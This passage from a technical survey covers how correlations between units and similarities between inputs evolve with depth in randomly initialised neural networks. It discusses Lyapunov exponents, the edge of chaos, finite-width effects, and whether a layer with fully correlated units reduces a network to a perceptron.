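They proved this for normal weights and conjectured that it holds more widely. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, then proved the even spread for any weight distribution with mean zero, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. The last condition excludes weights that take only a few values, such as +1 and −1. With such weights, two rows can be identical by chance, and a sufficiently deep product has rank exactly one with positive probability. The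 universality applies only to the overall distribution, and at a fixed width the individual exponents still depend on how the weights are drawn.

ReLU sets some units to zero, so the matrices in the product are no longer invertible and the classical theorems don't apply directly. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the singular values of a random ReLU network's Jacobian at one input have exactly the same distribution as those of a matrix product in which independent coin flips switch each unit on or off.

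*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of model to prove that the leading exponents exist and are all different. The proof allows any probability p that a unit is on. Because an infinitely deep network would eventually have a layer with every unit off, it requires at least r units to be on in each layer. The top r exponents are then strictly ordered, and all further singular values shrink faster than exponentially. The closed formula for the exponents replaces N by the number of units that are on, averaged over the coin flips. With half the units on, the gap between the top two exponents is about 1/N instead of 1/(2N), so directions separate about twice as fast as in a linear network of the same width. The paper also gives a correction of order 1/L to the average exponents for networks of finite depth.

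Hanin and Nica measured how much the size of the signal varies between random networks. They fix one input direction and follow its squared length through L layers of width N. For normal weights, the logarithm of the squared length is approximately normal with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

β = (3/p − 1) L/N.

This gives β = 2L/N for a linear network and 5L/N for a ReLU network. The average squared length is always 1, but the median is e^{−β/2}. In a ReLU network with 500 units per layer and 100 layers, β is 1 and the median is 0.61. In a ReLU network whose depth is twice its width, β is 10 and the median is below 0.01. Half of the average then comes from about one network in 1,300, in which the squared length exceeds 148. These rare draws inflate the ratio of averages.

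### The ratio of depth to width

All of these quantities depend on depth L and width N mainly through the ratio L/N, so doubling both leaves the degree of collapse about the same.

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin make this ratio central to their account of deep networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). Their basic example is again a linear network with norm-preserving random weights. They fix one input and ask how the squared sums of two different units, j and k, vary together over random draws of the weights. In layer ℓ the covariance is

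Cov(hⱼ², hₖ²) = ((1 + 2/N)^{ℓ−1} − 1) G²,

where G is the average of h². In the first hidden layer the covariance is zero, because the sums there are independent normal numbers. In later layers, both units receive the same vector from below. If that vector happens to be long, both sums are likely to be large. For small L/N the covariance is about 2(ℓ − 1)/N times G², and when N and L grow together with r = L/N fixed, the factor becomes e^{2r} − 1. At r = 0.2 it is 0.49.

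This covariance is taken over networks for one input, whereas unit correlation is taken over inputs for one network, but the same factor governs both. R's numerator and denominator are averages of products of four unit values, and so is Cov(hⱼ², hₖ²). Solving the recursion for R exactly, starting from unrelated units, gives

R = (a − b)/(a + 2b), with a = (1 + 2/N)^{ℓ+1} and b = (1 − 1/N)^{ℓ+1}.

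The result depends on which limit is taken first. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the units in a layer become independent and R goes to 0. If the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, R goes to 1 and the outputs vary widely between random draws of the weights. An infinite-width theory therefore cannot describe correlation between units, although the representations of different inputs can still converge in it.

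*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) extends the analysis to a broad class of nonlinear activation functions. For these too, the ratio of depth to width, L/N, acts as an effective depth that controls both the fluctuations of single units and the correlations between units. Corrections of order 1/Nᵏ often grow like Lᵏ, so they are not negligible even in a wide network if its depth grows in proportion to its width.

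Roberts, Yaida and Hanin see some benefit in these correlations. In the limit they study, infinitely wide networks have no interactions between the units of a layer and cannot learn new representations from data. They argue that a useful network needs L/N above zero but well below 1. This argument concerns training, so the collapse calculations, which cover only random weights, neither support nor contradict it.

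### Deep Gaussian processes

The idea that depth leaves a single direction predates the vanishing node indicator. Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014) studied deep Gaussian processes in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal, and a deep one feeds the outputs of several such functions into the next layer of functions. This model corresponds to a neural network with infinitely many hidden units in each layer but only D numbers passed from each layer to the next.

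They proved that, for a common class of Gaussian processes, the Jacobian of the whole model is a product of independent matrices with independent normal entries. This is the same product as in the linear network, with D in place of N. As the number of layers grows, one singular value dominates and the model retains only a single degree of freedom, so moving the input in most directions barely changes the output. Having infinitely many hidden units doesn't prevent this, because each layer passes only D numbers to the next.

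The average size of a deep function's derivative can conceal this collapse, as the case of one unit per layer (D = 1) shows. The derivative is then a product of L independent normal numbers. Duvenaud and colleagues give the parameter setting that keeps its average size constant at every depth, but its typical size still falls by about a third per layer, to 0.017 after ten layers. The functions become nearly flat almost everywhere, with rare and very steep jumps. Once a layer has mapped two inputs to the same value, no later layer can separate them, so they propose feeding the original input into every layer.

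Tong and Choi (2020), in *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems*, study a related failure, in which the distance between the outputs for any two inputs shrinks to zero with depth. For the most common type of process, with m outputs per layer, variance σ² and length scale w, this happens if mσ²/w² is below 1. This quantity is the average factor by which one layer multiplies a small squared distance. Some other types of process, and models with a suitable nonzero mean function, avoid the failure. The condition concerns the size of signals, while the dominance of one direction does not depend on size. A model can therefore keep different inputs a nonzero distance apart and still respond mainly to one direction of change.

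### Why covariances can fall while correlations rise

*Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks* (Huang, 2018) appears to contradict part of this picture. In random tanh networks, Huang found that the effective number of units falls with depth, as expected, but also that the units can become decorrelated. Since 1/R falls exactly when R rises, the two findings can't refer to the same kind of correlation.

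Huang finds that dimensionality and "correlation strength" both fall with depth. These results are compatible because his dimensionality is 1/R, while his correlation strength is the average squared covariance between different units, not divided by their variances. In his main example the weight variance is 0.8/N, which is too small to preserve signals, so each layer shrinks the variances and the covariances with them. A linear network with this weight variance shows both trends if it is much wider than it is deep and starts from unrelated units with variance 1.

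| Layer | Average variance | N × mean squared covariance | N × mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 20 |

The covariances rise briefly and then fall, while the correlations grow steadily. Huang explains the brief rise with an "operating point", a level of covariance that a layer leaves unchanged. Weaker covariances grow towards this level and stronger ones shrink.

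His equations for dimensionality, derived independently, agree with Chang and Lin's formula. In the notation used here, they give N·R′ = N·R + Υ, so N·R grows by Υ with each layer. Υ is the average fourth power of the slope divided by the square of the average squared slope, or μ₂/μ₁², which is also the value of Chang and Lin's bracket for normal weights.

Huang compared his theory with simulations of ten networks at each width, using 100,000 sampled inputs, and they agreed very well. He also found that dimensionality hardly changes in deep layers and attributed this to a term that shrinks towards zero. However, that term contains the square of the average variance, which also appears in the numerator of his formula and cancels. The curve of dimensionality against depth flattens because the effective number of units falls roughly as N/ℓ, so each further layer removes a smaller share.

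In the same work, he trained deep belief networks, which learn to generate data one layer at a time, on 60,000 artificial examples. Dimensionality again fell with depth. Within a layer, it rose and then fell during training.

Huang's random weights are independent of one another. In the sequel, *Weakly-correlated synapses promote dimension reduction in deep neural networks*, Zhou and Huang (2020) slightly correlate the weights that two units in a layer apply to the same input. A correlation of c adds about c² to R per layer, on top of the usual growth of about 1/N, so even a very small c matters. At width 500, c = 0.045 doubles the rate of collapse in a nearly linear network. Their simulations of networks with 200 units per layer, averaged over ten networks, confirmed the faster fall in dimensionality. The unnormalised covariances also faded more slowly.

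In early layers, the nonlinearity can instead make units less alike. In Zhou and Huang's equation, correlated weights also multiply the old value of N·R by a factor that can be less than 1 near the input and rises towards 1 with depth. If the incoming units are already strongly correlated, this reduction can outweigh the additions to N·R, so that one layer temporarily increases the effective number of units.

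## Why different inputs become more alike with each layer

The activation function makes different inputs more alike with each layer, even in an infinitely wide network. The correlation between units, by contrast, fades as layers get wider and disappears in the limit of infinite width. The convergence of inputs is easiest to calculate in an infinitely wide ReLU network, where the randomness of the weights averages out and the angle between two inputs follows an exact rule.

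### The angle between two inputs in a ReLU network

Suppose the activations of two inputs in some layer make an angle θ. Each unit in the next layer forms one sum for each input. Over the random weights, and after rescaling to variance 1, the two sums g and g′ are normal with correlation cos θ. With infinitely many units, averages over the layer equal expected values, so the next cosine is

cos θ′ = E[φ(g)φ(g′)] / E[φ(g)²],

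where φ is ReLU. The denominator is ½. For the numerator, write g = r cos α and g′ = r cos(α − θ), where α is a uniformly random direction and r² averages 2. Both sums are positive when α lies in an arc of length π − θ, and integrating the product over that arc gives [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/(2π). Therefore

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) credits the integral to Cho and Saul (2009). Two orthogonal inputs have θ = π/2, so after one layer their cosine is 1/π, or 0.318. ReLU outputs have a positive mean, which gives even unrelated activation vectors a positive cosine. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the following values.

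| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.681 | 0.871 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Angle | 90° | 71° | 60° | 53° | 47° | 29° | 9° | 5° |

For small angles, expanding both sides of the rule gives θ′² ≈ θ²(1 − 2θ/(3π)), or θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π). The reciprocal 1/θ then grows by about 1/(3π) per layer, so after many layers

θ ≈ 3π/ℓ,

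whatever the starting angle. At layer 100 this formula gives 0.094 radians, about 10% above the exact value.

Two inputs become more alike only because of units whose weighted sum is positive for one input and negative for the other. These units make up a fraction θ/π of the layer, where θ is the angle between the layer's two input vectors, and ReLU clips part of the difference between the inputs there. As the inputs get closer, fewer units have sums with opposite signs, so convergence slows. Changing the weight scale doesn't help, because in a ReLU network without biases it multiplies both activation vectors by the same factor and leaves the angle between them unchanged.

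### Order, chaos and the edge between them

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* extends the calculation to other activation functions, with weight variance σ_w²/N and bias variance σ_b². The average square q of a unit's sums usually settles at a fixed value q*, often within about 4 layers for tanh. The cosine c between two inputs' sums then changes from layer to layer according to a rule called the correlation map, and takes about 20 layers to settle.

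Identical inputs always stay identical, so the map always sends c = 1 to 1. Whether nearly identical inputs move closer together depends on the slope of the map at that point,

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²], with z a standard normal variable.

If the two inputs' sums at a unit differ by a small δ, the unit's outputs differ by φ′δ, and the next weights multiply the average squared difference by σ_w². So χ is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small squared distance. The same factor cancels out of Chang and Lin's formula for unit correlation.

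If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and all inputs converge to the same representation. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate until their cosine reaches a lower fixed point c*. The weights and the nonlinearity make inputs less alike, while the biases make them more alike because they are the same for every input. As σ_w grows, c* falls towards 0. The boundary between the phases, χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos.

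The theory depends on q becoming deterministic in wide layers. Long and Sedghi (2019) proved this in *On the effect of the activation function* for any fixed depth and all activation functions used in practice, and constructed other activation functions for which it is false.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) derives how quickly the cosine c between two inputs approaches its fixed point. After ℓ layers, the gap shrinks like e^{−ℓ/ξ}, where ξ = −1/ln χ in the ordered phase. At χ = 0.9 the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 9.5 layers, and at χ = 0.99 every 100 layers. In the chaotic phase, the slope at c* replaces χ. Depth erases the original similarity of two inputs in both phases, because all pairs approach the same cosine, which is 1 in the ordered phase and c* in the chaotic phase. At the edge between the phases, ξ is infinite. In the paper's experiments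 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained only if their depth was not much larger than ξ.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the edge of chaos. If each input has its own random set of dropped units, even two copies of the same input produce different activations, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that ξ then stays finite at every weight scale, for any nonzero dropout rate.

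An infinite ξ means only that the exponential rate is zero. For ReLU, the slope φ′ is 1 for half of the sums and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2 and the edge is at σ_w² = 2. *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes that this matches the initialisation of He and colleagues. Inputs still merge at the edge, but 1 − c falls as a power of depth, about 44/ℓ², instead of exponentially.

Smooth activation functions merge inputs more slowly. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, the decorrelation ε = 1 − c at the edge follows

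ε′ = ε − κε², with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* z)²].

The solution is ε = ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ), which approaches 1/(κℓ) for large ℓ, whatever the starting value ε₀. The rate κ depends on how strongly the activation function curves over the range of the sums. For tanh with q* = 0.14, κ is about 0.02, so 96 layers reduce ε from 0.5 to about 0.25. A ReLU network of the same depth reduces it to about 0.004. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022) showed that activation functions that become closer to linear as the network grows can keep the angle from vanishing altogether.

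*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) criticises papers in this literature for equating preserved correlations with "signal propagation" without defining the term. It also argues that a change in correlation does not by itself show that the signal is lost. The objection is fair, because adding the same offset to every representation raises their cosine similarity without destroying information.

The 2026 paper on finite-width shift measures the loss more directly. It passes 128 pairs of inputs with widely varying similarities through random 40-layer tanh networks of width 64 to 512, and estimates how many bits a pair's final similarity carries about its initial similarity. In a finite network, the final similarity varies randomly even between pairs that start out equally similar, and once merging has squeezed the differences between pairs enough, this noise hides them. Without the noise,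 merging would do no harm. For small q*, where merging is weak, the estimate is about ½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L), which is 0.57 bits when depth equals width and 1.85 bits when the network is ten times wider than deep. Tanh networks at the edge transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times as many bits as ReLU networks, which can't avoid merging.

### What finite width adds to the merging

In 2023 Jakub and Nica calculated the angle in ReLU networks whose layers have a finite width N. For small angles and wide layers, the average change over random weights is

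ln sin²θ′ ≈ ln sin²θ − 2θ/(3π) − 2/N.

The term 2θ/(3π) is the effect of clipping at infinite width. The term 2/N remains even when the angle is almost zero. Two nearly identical inputs activate the same units, about N/2 of them, on which the layer acts as a random linear map. As in a linear network, the part of the second input's activations that is perpendicular to the first's has one fewer free dimension than the first's activations. On average, this lowers the logarithm of that part's squared length, relative to that of the first input's activations, by about 1/(N/2), or 2/N.

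The shrinking of 2θ/(3π) with the angle is what made infinite-width merging slow down. The constant 2/N doesn't shrink, so merging eventually becomes exponential. The angle θ ≈ 3π/ℓ makes the first term 2/ℓ, and this equals 2/N when ℓ = N. Combining both terms gives, for the typical angle,

θ ≈ 3π / (N(e^{ℓ/N} − 1)).

If the depth is much smaller than the width, this reduces to 3π/ℓ. If it is much larger, the angle falls like e^{−ℓ/N}. For a network of width 256 the formulas give:

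| Layers | Infinite width, 3π/ℓ | Width 256 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.1° | 1.2° | 0.58 |
| 512 | 1.1° | 0.33° | 0.31 |
| 1,280 | 0.42° | 0.014° | 0.03 |

Jakub and Nica tested their finite-width law on 5,000 randomly initialised networks of width 256, using the same two inputs, initially 0.1 radians apart. The average of ln sin²θ closely followed their prediction, while the infinite-width rule overestimated the angles. After 30 layers, the infinite-width rule predicts an angle of about 0.076 radians and the finite-width law about 0.067.

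The angle varied between networks by much more than this difference. Each layer adds about 8/N to the variance of ln sin²θ, so after 30 layers the standard deviation is nearly 1. In about a third of networks, the angle therefore differs from the typical one by more than a factor of 1.6. Jakub and Nica predicted the distribution by assuming that each layer changes ln sin²θ by a normally distributed amount. A statistical test could not distinguish their prediction from simulations at layer 1 (p = 0.987) or layer 30 (p = 0.186). Jakub and Nica also found that architectures with a smaller predicted final angle tended to be less accurate after training.

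Li and Nica (2023), in *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, proved a related limit for ordinary ReLU networks. As the network grows, the distribution of ℓ²(1 − c) comes to depend only on ℓ/N. Their simulation of 8,192 networks with 150 layers of 150 units agreed with the limiting distribution.

Because the variance is large, the typical network also behaves differently from the average over networks. If the logarithm of sin²θ changes by −2/N per layer on average and its variance grows by 8/N, the logarithm of the average of sin²θ changes by about −2/N + ½ · 8/N = +2/N. Random fluctuations shrink the typical angle but raise the average of sin²θ, because rare draws in which the inputs move apart dominate the average.

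The 2026 paper found the same difference between typical and average distances in tanh networks. It treats the logarithm of the squared distance between two close inputs as a random walk and calculates its drift. With width 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, on the infinite-width edge of chaos, the typical squared distance shrinks by a factor of 14 over 100 layers. To preserve the typical distance, σ_w² must rise by about 8/N, which is 0.12 at width 64, compared with 0.14 in simulation. To preserve the average distance, σ_w² must fall slightly. Earlier calculations averaged over networks and found no shift, but simulations of individual networks did find one. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to the difference between average and typical values. Someone who trains one network should expect the typical value.

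### Constant variance over weights, vanishing variance over inputs

Norm-preserving initialisation keeps the variance of a unit's sum constant, but this variance is taken over random weights as well as over inputs. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, split it into two parts:

total variance = average variance over inputs + average squared mean over inputs.

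Both averages on the right are over random networks. Because the weights have mean zero, a unit's mean over inputs averages to zero across networks, but in any one network it can be large and positive or large and negative. For unrelated, and so nearly orthogonal, inputs in a high-dimensional space, the share of the total variance that comes from the inputs is 1 − c, where c is from the ReLU table. The total variance is the same at every layer, but this share falls from 68% after one layer to 32% after four and 1.2% after 50. In a deep layer, almost every unit is therefore either on for nearly all inputs or off for nearly all of them, so the network computes an almost linear function of its inputs.

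In 2019 Luther and Seung simulated 30 random networks of 50 layers at each of several widths from 30 to 3,000. The variance over inputs fell more slowly in narrow networks than in wide ones, whereas Jakub and Nica found that inputs merge faster at finite width. The two findings are probably compatible, because the variance is an average of squared distances over all pairs of inputs. Pairs that happen to stay apart keep this average high even while the typical pair gets closer.

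Grzejdziak's 2023 thesis, *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks*, based on a paper with Marco Loog and David Tax, examines the same discrepancy in narrow networks. It tracks the kurtosis of a unit's sum, which is the sum's average fourth power divided by its squared variance. Kurtosis is large when rare extreme values account for most of the variance. With ReLU and normally distributed weights, the thesis's recursion multiplies the kurtosis by 1 + 5/N at each layer of width N. At width 10, that is a factor of 1.5 per layer, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 layers. The variance over random weights stays constant, but nearly all of it comes from a tiny fraction of networks with enormous outputs.

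Grzejdziak and his coauthors then randomly initialised 10,000 networks of width 10 and depth 100 and fed the whole CIFAR-10 training set through each. With He initialisation, the variance of the outputs across images was below 0.001 in 90% of the networks after 80 layers. The result was the same for three other random schemes, but a fifth scheme made the variance explode.

The thesis's argument from kurtosis to vanishing variance uses a formula for independent samples, but one network's outputs for different images share the same weights. The conclusion still holds for ReLU, because Hanin and Nica's result implies that the typical squared length of a signal is far below its average in a deep, narrow network. The whole output shrinks in these networks, even without an activation function, so multiplying it by a large constant would restore its variance. Luther and Seung calculated a different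 effect, which occurs in wide ReLU networks. There the output keeps its size, but the part that depends on the input shrinks relative to the constant part, and rescaling doesn't change this ratio.

### Inputs driven apart

The opposite failure is easiest to see with the sign function, which outputs +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one. Two sums with correlation cos θ have opposite signs with probability θ/π, so the next cosine is on average

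cos θ′ = 1 − 2θ/π = (2/π) arcsin(cos θ).

The cosine between two inputs falls from 0.99 to 0.91, 0.73, 0.52, 0.35, 0.23 and 0.14 over the next six layers. Nearby inputs separate especially fast, with an angle of 0.01 radians growing to 0.11 after a single layer. Once the cosine is small, each layer multiplies it by about 2/π, or 0.64, so the inputs approach orthogonality.

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) treats a random sign network as a function to be learned from examples, not as the starting point of training. The network has n inputs of ±1 and n units per layer. The paper proves that after a number of layers of order log log n, the representations of any two inputs that are neither equal nor opposite are very likely to have a cosine below a small constant. The average cosine then shrinks exponentially with depth, so the network's outputs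 for the two inputs are almost independent over the random weights. As a result, no function chosen before the weights are drawn can match the network well. For a typical draw, the correlation between the function and the network falls exponentially with depth until it reaches a floor of order 2^{−n/2}.

From this they derive a limit for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages measured to some tolerance. They count gradient descent among these algorithms. If the number of queries is polynomial in the depth, the algorithms' improvement over guessing falls exponentially with depth. Once the depth grows faster than log n, no such algorithm can learn these networks efficiently. No result of this kind could prove a faster than exponential decline, because a linear function has a correlation of about 0.8^h with a sign network of depth h.

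For ReLU the same result is only a conjecture, and it applies to networks that subtract the mean and rescale the outputs of each layer. With the mean subtracted, the ReLU map reduces a cosine of 0.5 to 0.43 instead of raising it to 0.61. Das and colleagues note that without this normalisation, the outputs concentrate near one value as depth increases and the function becomes trivially easy to learn. By contrast, a random network that separates its inputs resembles noise.

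They tested this in 2019 with random networks of width 50, with 512 inputs and 2 to 20 layers. Each network labelled 10 million examples, which were used to train a second network with the same architecture but no access to the first network's weights. They measured the test AUC, the probability that the second network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For sign, ReLU and sigmoid units, it fell from nearly 1 at small depths to 0.5, the level of chance. With sigmoid units it was still 0.95 at depth 11 and then dropped abruptly. Second networks with up to twice the width and six more layers did no better.

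### Merging inputs and correlated units compared

In an infinitely wide ReLU network, different inputs become more alike with each layer while the units remain nearly uncorrelated. Li and Nica's equations show that, given the layer below, the units of the next layer are independent draws from one distribution, which depends only on the lengths of the inputs' activations and the angles between them. With infinitely many units, the draws match that distribution exactly, so R depends only on those lengths and angles.

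If 1,000 mutually orthogonal inputs of equal length pass through 50 infinitely wide ReLU layers, any two of them end up with a cosine of 0.988, or an angle of 9 degrees. Every pair has the same cosine, so subtracting the means leaves 999 directions with equal variance. R is therefore 1/999, and the effective number of units is 999, the same as in the first layer. The inputs are now close together, but the small differences between them still span 999 directions. R is larger if the inputs have few independent directions, as with the four inputs of XOR, but the cause is the data, not the random weights.

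In a linear network of finite width, units become correlated with depth, but different inputs don't necessarily become more alike. As R approaches 1, the activations of any two inputs approach a single line through the origin. A linear map has no offset to pull them to the same side of the origin, so the angle between them can approach 180 degrees as easily as 0.

Both effects occur in a ReLU network of finite width, and Jakub and Nica's law has a term for each. The term 2θ/(3π) comes from the activation function. The term 2/N is twice the gap of about 1/N between the network's two leading Lyapunov exponents, so it describes the same stretching towards one direction that makes units correlated. In a ReLU network 4,096 units wide, ten layers bring orthogonal inputs within about 29 degrees of each other, but the stretching takes thousands of layers to make a single direction dominate.

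## Whether correlated units reduce a network to a single perceptron

Chang and Lin conclude that a deep network cannot learn XOR. They argue that depth drives R towards 1, that a layer with R = 1 has one effective unit, and that a network with one effective unit per layer is a perceptron, which cannot compute XOR. Calculations for random weights support the claim about depth, although R comes close to 1 only when the depth is at least comparable to the width. That no perceptron computes XOR is a theorem. The steps from one effective unit to a perceptron, and from what a network computes before training to what it can learn, are less secure.

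### The network collapse theorem

Chang and Lin's network collapse theorem concerns the case R = 1, in which a whole layer does the work of one unit. The proof needs only the definition of R as a variance-weighted average of squared correlations. No squared correlation exceeds 1, so the average equals 1 only if every pair of units that vary at all has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Each unit is then a multiple of any other plus a constant, and a single number z per input determines the whole layer:

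xᵢ = mᵢ + aᵢz.

Unit j of the next layer forms the sum

hⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ = (bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢmᵢ) + (Σᵢ Wⱼᵢaᵢ) z.

If the correlation R between every pair of units in a layer equals 1 over a set of inputs, the output of each unit i on those inputs can be written as aᵢz + bᵢ, where z is the output of any one unit in the layer. That one unit can then replace the whole layer if its weight to unit j in the next layer is Σᵢ Wⱼᵢaᵢ and the bias of unit j increases by Σᵢ Wⱼᵢbᵢ. In a 500-unit layer, the other 499 units are redundant, at least on those inputs.

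A perceptron forms only one weighted sum of its input's coordinates and splits the range of that sum at only one point. The theorem shows that a layer with R = 1 passes on one number per input, but that number need not be a weighted sum of the coordinates, and later layers may do more with it than split its range once.

### When the conclusion is correct

Chang and Lin's conclusion holds if R equals exactly 1 in every hidden layer and the activation function is monotone, meaning its output never falls as the sum rises. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are monotone.

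To prove this, take a unit in the first hidden layer whose output is not constant. Its output is φ(s + b), where s is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it never falls as s rises. Since R = 1, the output of every other unit in the layer is a multiple of this one plus a constant. Each sum in the second layer therefore has the same form, and applying φ to it gives an output that is monotone in s. The same argument applies to each later layer, starting from a non-constant unit in the layer before. The output unit then applies a threshold to a quantity that is monotone in s, so its answer changes at most once as s increases. On any finite set of inputs, some perceptron therefore gives the same answers. If all the units in some layer are constant, the network's output is constant too, and a perceptron can also produce that.

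The proof fails if the activation function isn't monotonic. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, dips to about −0.17 when its input sum is −0.75 and returns to zero for very negative sums. A GELU unit with weights of 1.5 and 1.5 and a bias of −2.25 outputs about −0.03 when neither of XOR's inputs is 1, −0.17 when one is, and 0.58 when both are. An output unit that returns 1 when this value is below −0.1 computes XOR. A network whose only hidden layer is 500 copies of this GELU unit therefore has R = 1 and can still compute XOR.

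### XOR after a collapsed layer

With ReLU units, a collapse in one layer is also compatible with XOR. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, present a small network that they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Let s = x₁ + x₂. Two hidden units both receive s, one with a bias of 0 and the other with a bias of −1, and the output unit combines them with weights 1 and −2. The result is

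s − 2·max(0, s − 1).

| Inputs | s | First hidden unit, max(0, s) | Second hidden unit, max(0, s − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Over the four inputs, the two hidden units have a correlation of 0.82. R is 0.87, so they count as 1.15 effective units. If we insert a layer of 500 units that all output s before these two, the new layer has R = 1 exactly, but the two units still receive s and the network still computes XOR. The bias of a ReLU unit sets the point at which its output bends, so two units with different biases can compute different functions of s, which is enough for XOR even though the layer before them has only a single direction.

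More units allow more complicated functions of s. If s is the sum of n bits, their parity (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise) equals s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − …, which uses n units. For any finite dataset, almost every choice of weights gives distinct inputs distinct values of s, so a wide enough layer of differently biased units can assign any label to each input.

The weights needed for this can be very large. If 60,000 inputs spread over a range of length 1, neighbouring values of s are about 1/60,000 apart, and a label that changes from one neighbour to the next requires a slope of order 60,000. So a single direction can be enough in principle to fit some labels that no practical training run would fit using that direction alone.

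The remaining direction can also be the answer itself. Jurafsky and Martin's output unit is another ReLU, and its values on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. If a further layer of 500 units copies this number, that layer has R = 1, and a final threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly. A classifier with two classes needs only one number at the end, so R = 1 in its last hidden layer does no harm. Chang and Lin expect high redundancy among the units of a well-trained classifier. R = 1 is much more restrictive in the first hidden layer, because z and every later layer can then depend on the input only through one weighted sum.

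A network can compute XOR even when R is nearly 1 in its only hidden layer. If we scale down the second of Jurafsky and Martin's two hidden units by a factor of 1,000 and change its output weight from −2 to −2,000, the network computes exactly the same function, but R becomes 0.99999975 and the layer has 1.00000025 effective units. The network still needs the second direction to compute XOR, but activations along it are now so small that they barely affect R.

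The size of the later weights decides whether such a direction matters. Since Σλₖ² is at most λ₁Σλₖ, R is at most the strongest direction's share of the variance. All other directions together hold at most a share 1 − R. If the layer's total variance is V and the output unit's weights form a vector of length ‖w‖, the other directions contribute a part with standard deviation at most

‖w‖ · √((1 − R)V)

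to the output unit's sum. With R = 0.99, V = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, this is at most 0.1. The output is then close to a function of one number, and only large weights can change that.

Rounding limits how far later weights can recover a weak direction. A linear network with normally distributed weights keeps its full rank, so in exact arithmetic a final layer could undo all the stretching. But in a wide and deep network, the median direction's variance falls to about 0.5ᴸ after L layers. After 47 layers, activations along that direction are about 10⁻⁷ times as large as those along the strongest, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding then erases about half of the directions, and later weights cannot recover them.

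### How wide the layers have to be

Whether a network has lost capacity depends on the kind of capacity. The architecture's capacity covers what the network can compute under every possible setting of its weights. Capacity at initialisation is what it computes with random weights, and reachable capacity is what training finds from a given start. How the initial weights are drawn cannot change the architecture's capacity, since that already includes every setting. If the weights are normally distributed, training also has some chance, however small, of starting in any region of possible settings.

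The architecture's capacity does depend on width. Hanin and Sellke (2017) showed in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* that, for d inputs and one output, a deep enough ReLU network with d + 1 units in every hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the d-dimensional unit cube to any accuracy. If no hidden layer has more than d units, some continuous functions cannot be approximated to arbitrary accuracy at any depth. For m outputs, the minimum width lies between d + 1 and d + m.

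Their construction uses d units per layer to carry the input forward unchanged, which works with ReLU once a shift has made all the inputs positive. The last unit holds a running value y. In each layer, the weights subtract a linear function ℓ(x) of the input from y, ReLU sets a negative result to zero, and the next weights add ℓ(x) back. This replaces y with max(y, ℓ(x)), and changing the signs gives the minimum. A long enough sequence of maxima and minima can approximate any continuous function.

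The construction is exact for a finite set of inputs. Each input after the first takes one maximum and one minimum, so P inputs need at most 2P − 1 steps. A network 785 units wide and about 120,000 layers deep could assign any labels to 60,000 images of 784 pixels. A continuous function can need far more depth. For a function with slope at most 1 on the ten-dimensional cube, the bound at an accuracy of 0.1 is (c · 31.6)¹¹ layers for some constant c, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ if c = 1.

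*Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a deep network of width 5d (or 10, if that is larger) can approximate any network of width n and depth L on most inputs. The required depth grows like n²L², apart from a logarithmic factor. If n is 500, L is 3 and d is 20, the narrow network has 100 units per layer and, ignoring constants and the logarithm, a few million layers.

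*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) shows that in a narrow network, any set of inputs with equal output must extend to infinity. Suppose there are n ≥ 2 inputs and n units in every hidden layer, the weight matrices are invertible and the activation function is one-to-one. The hidden layers together then map the input space one-to-one onto an open region of n-dimensional space. The output layer takes a weighted sum, so the inputs that share one output value correspond to a flat slice through this region. The slice continues to the region's edge, which corresponds to inputs infinitely far away. Johnson proves that this also holds for limits of such networks, which extends the result to ReLU, non-invertible weights and narrower layers.

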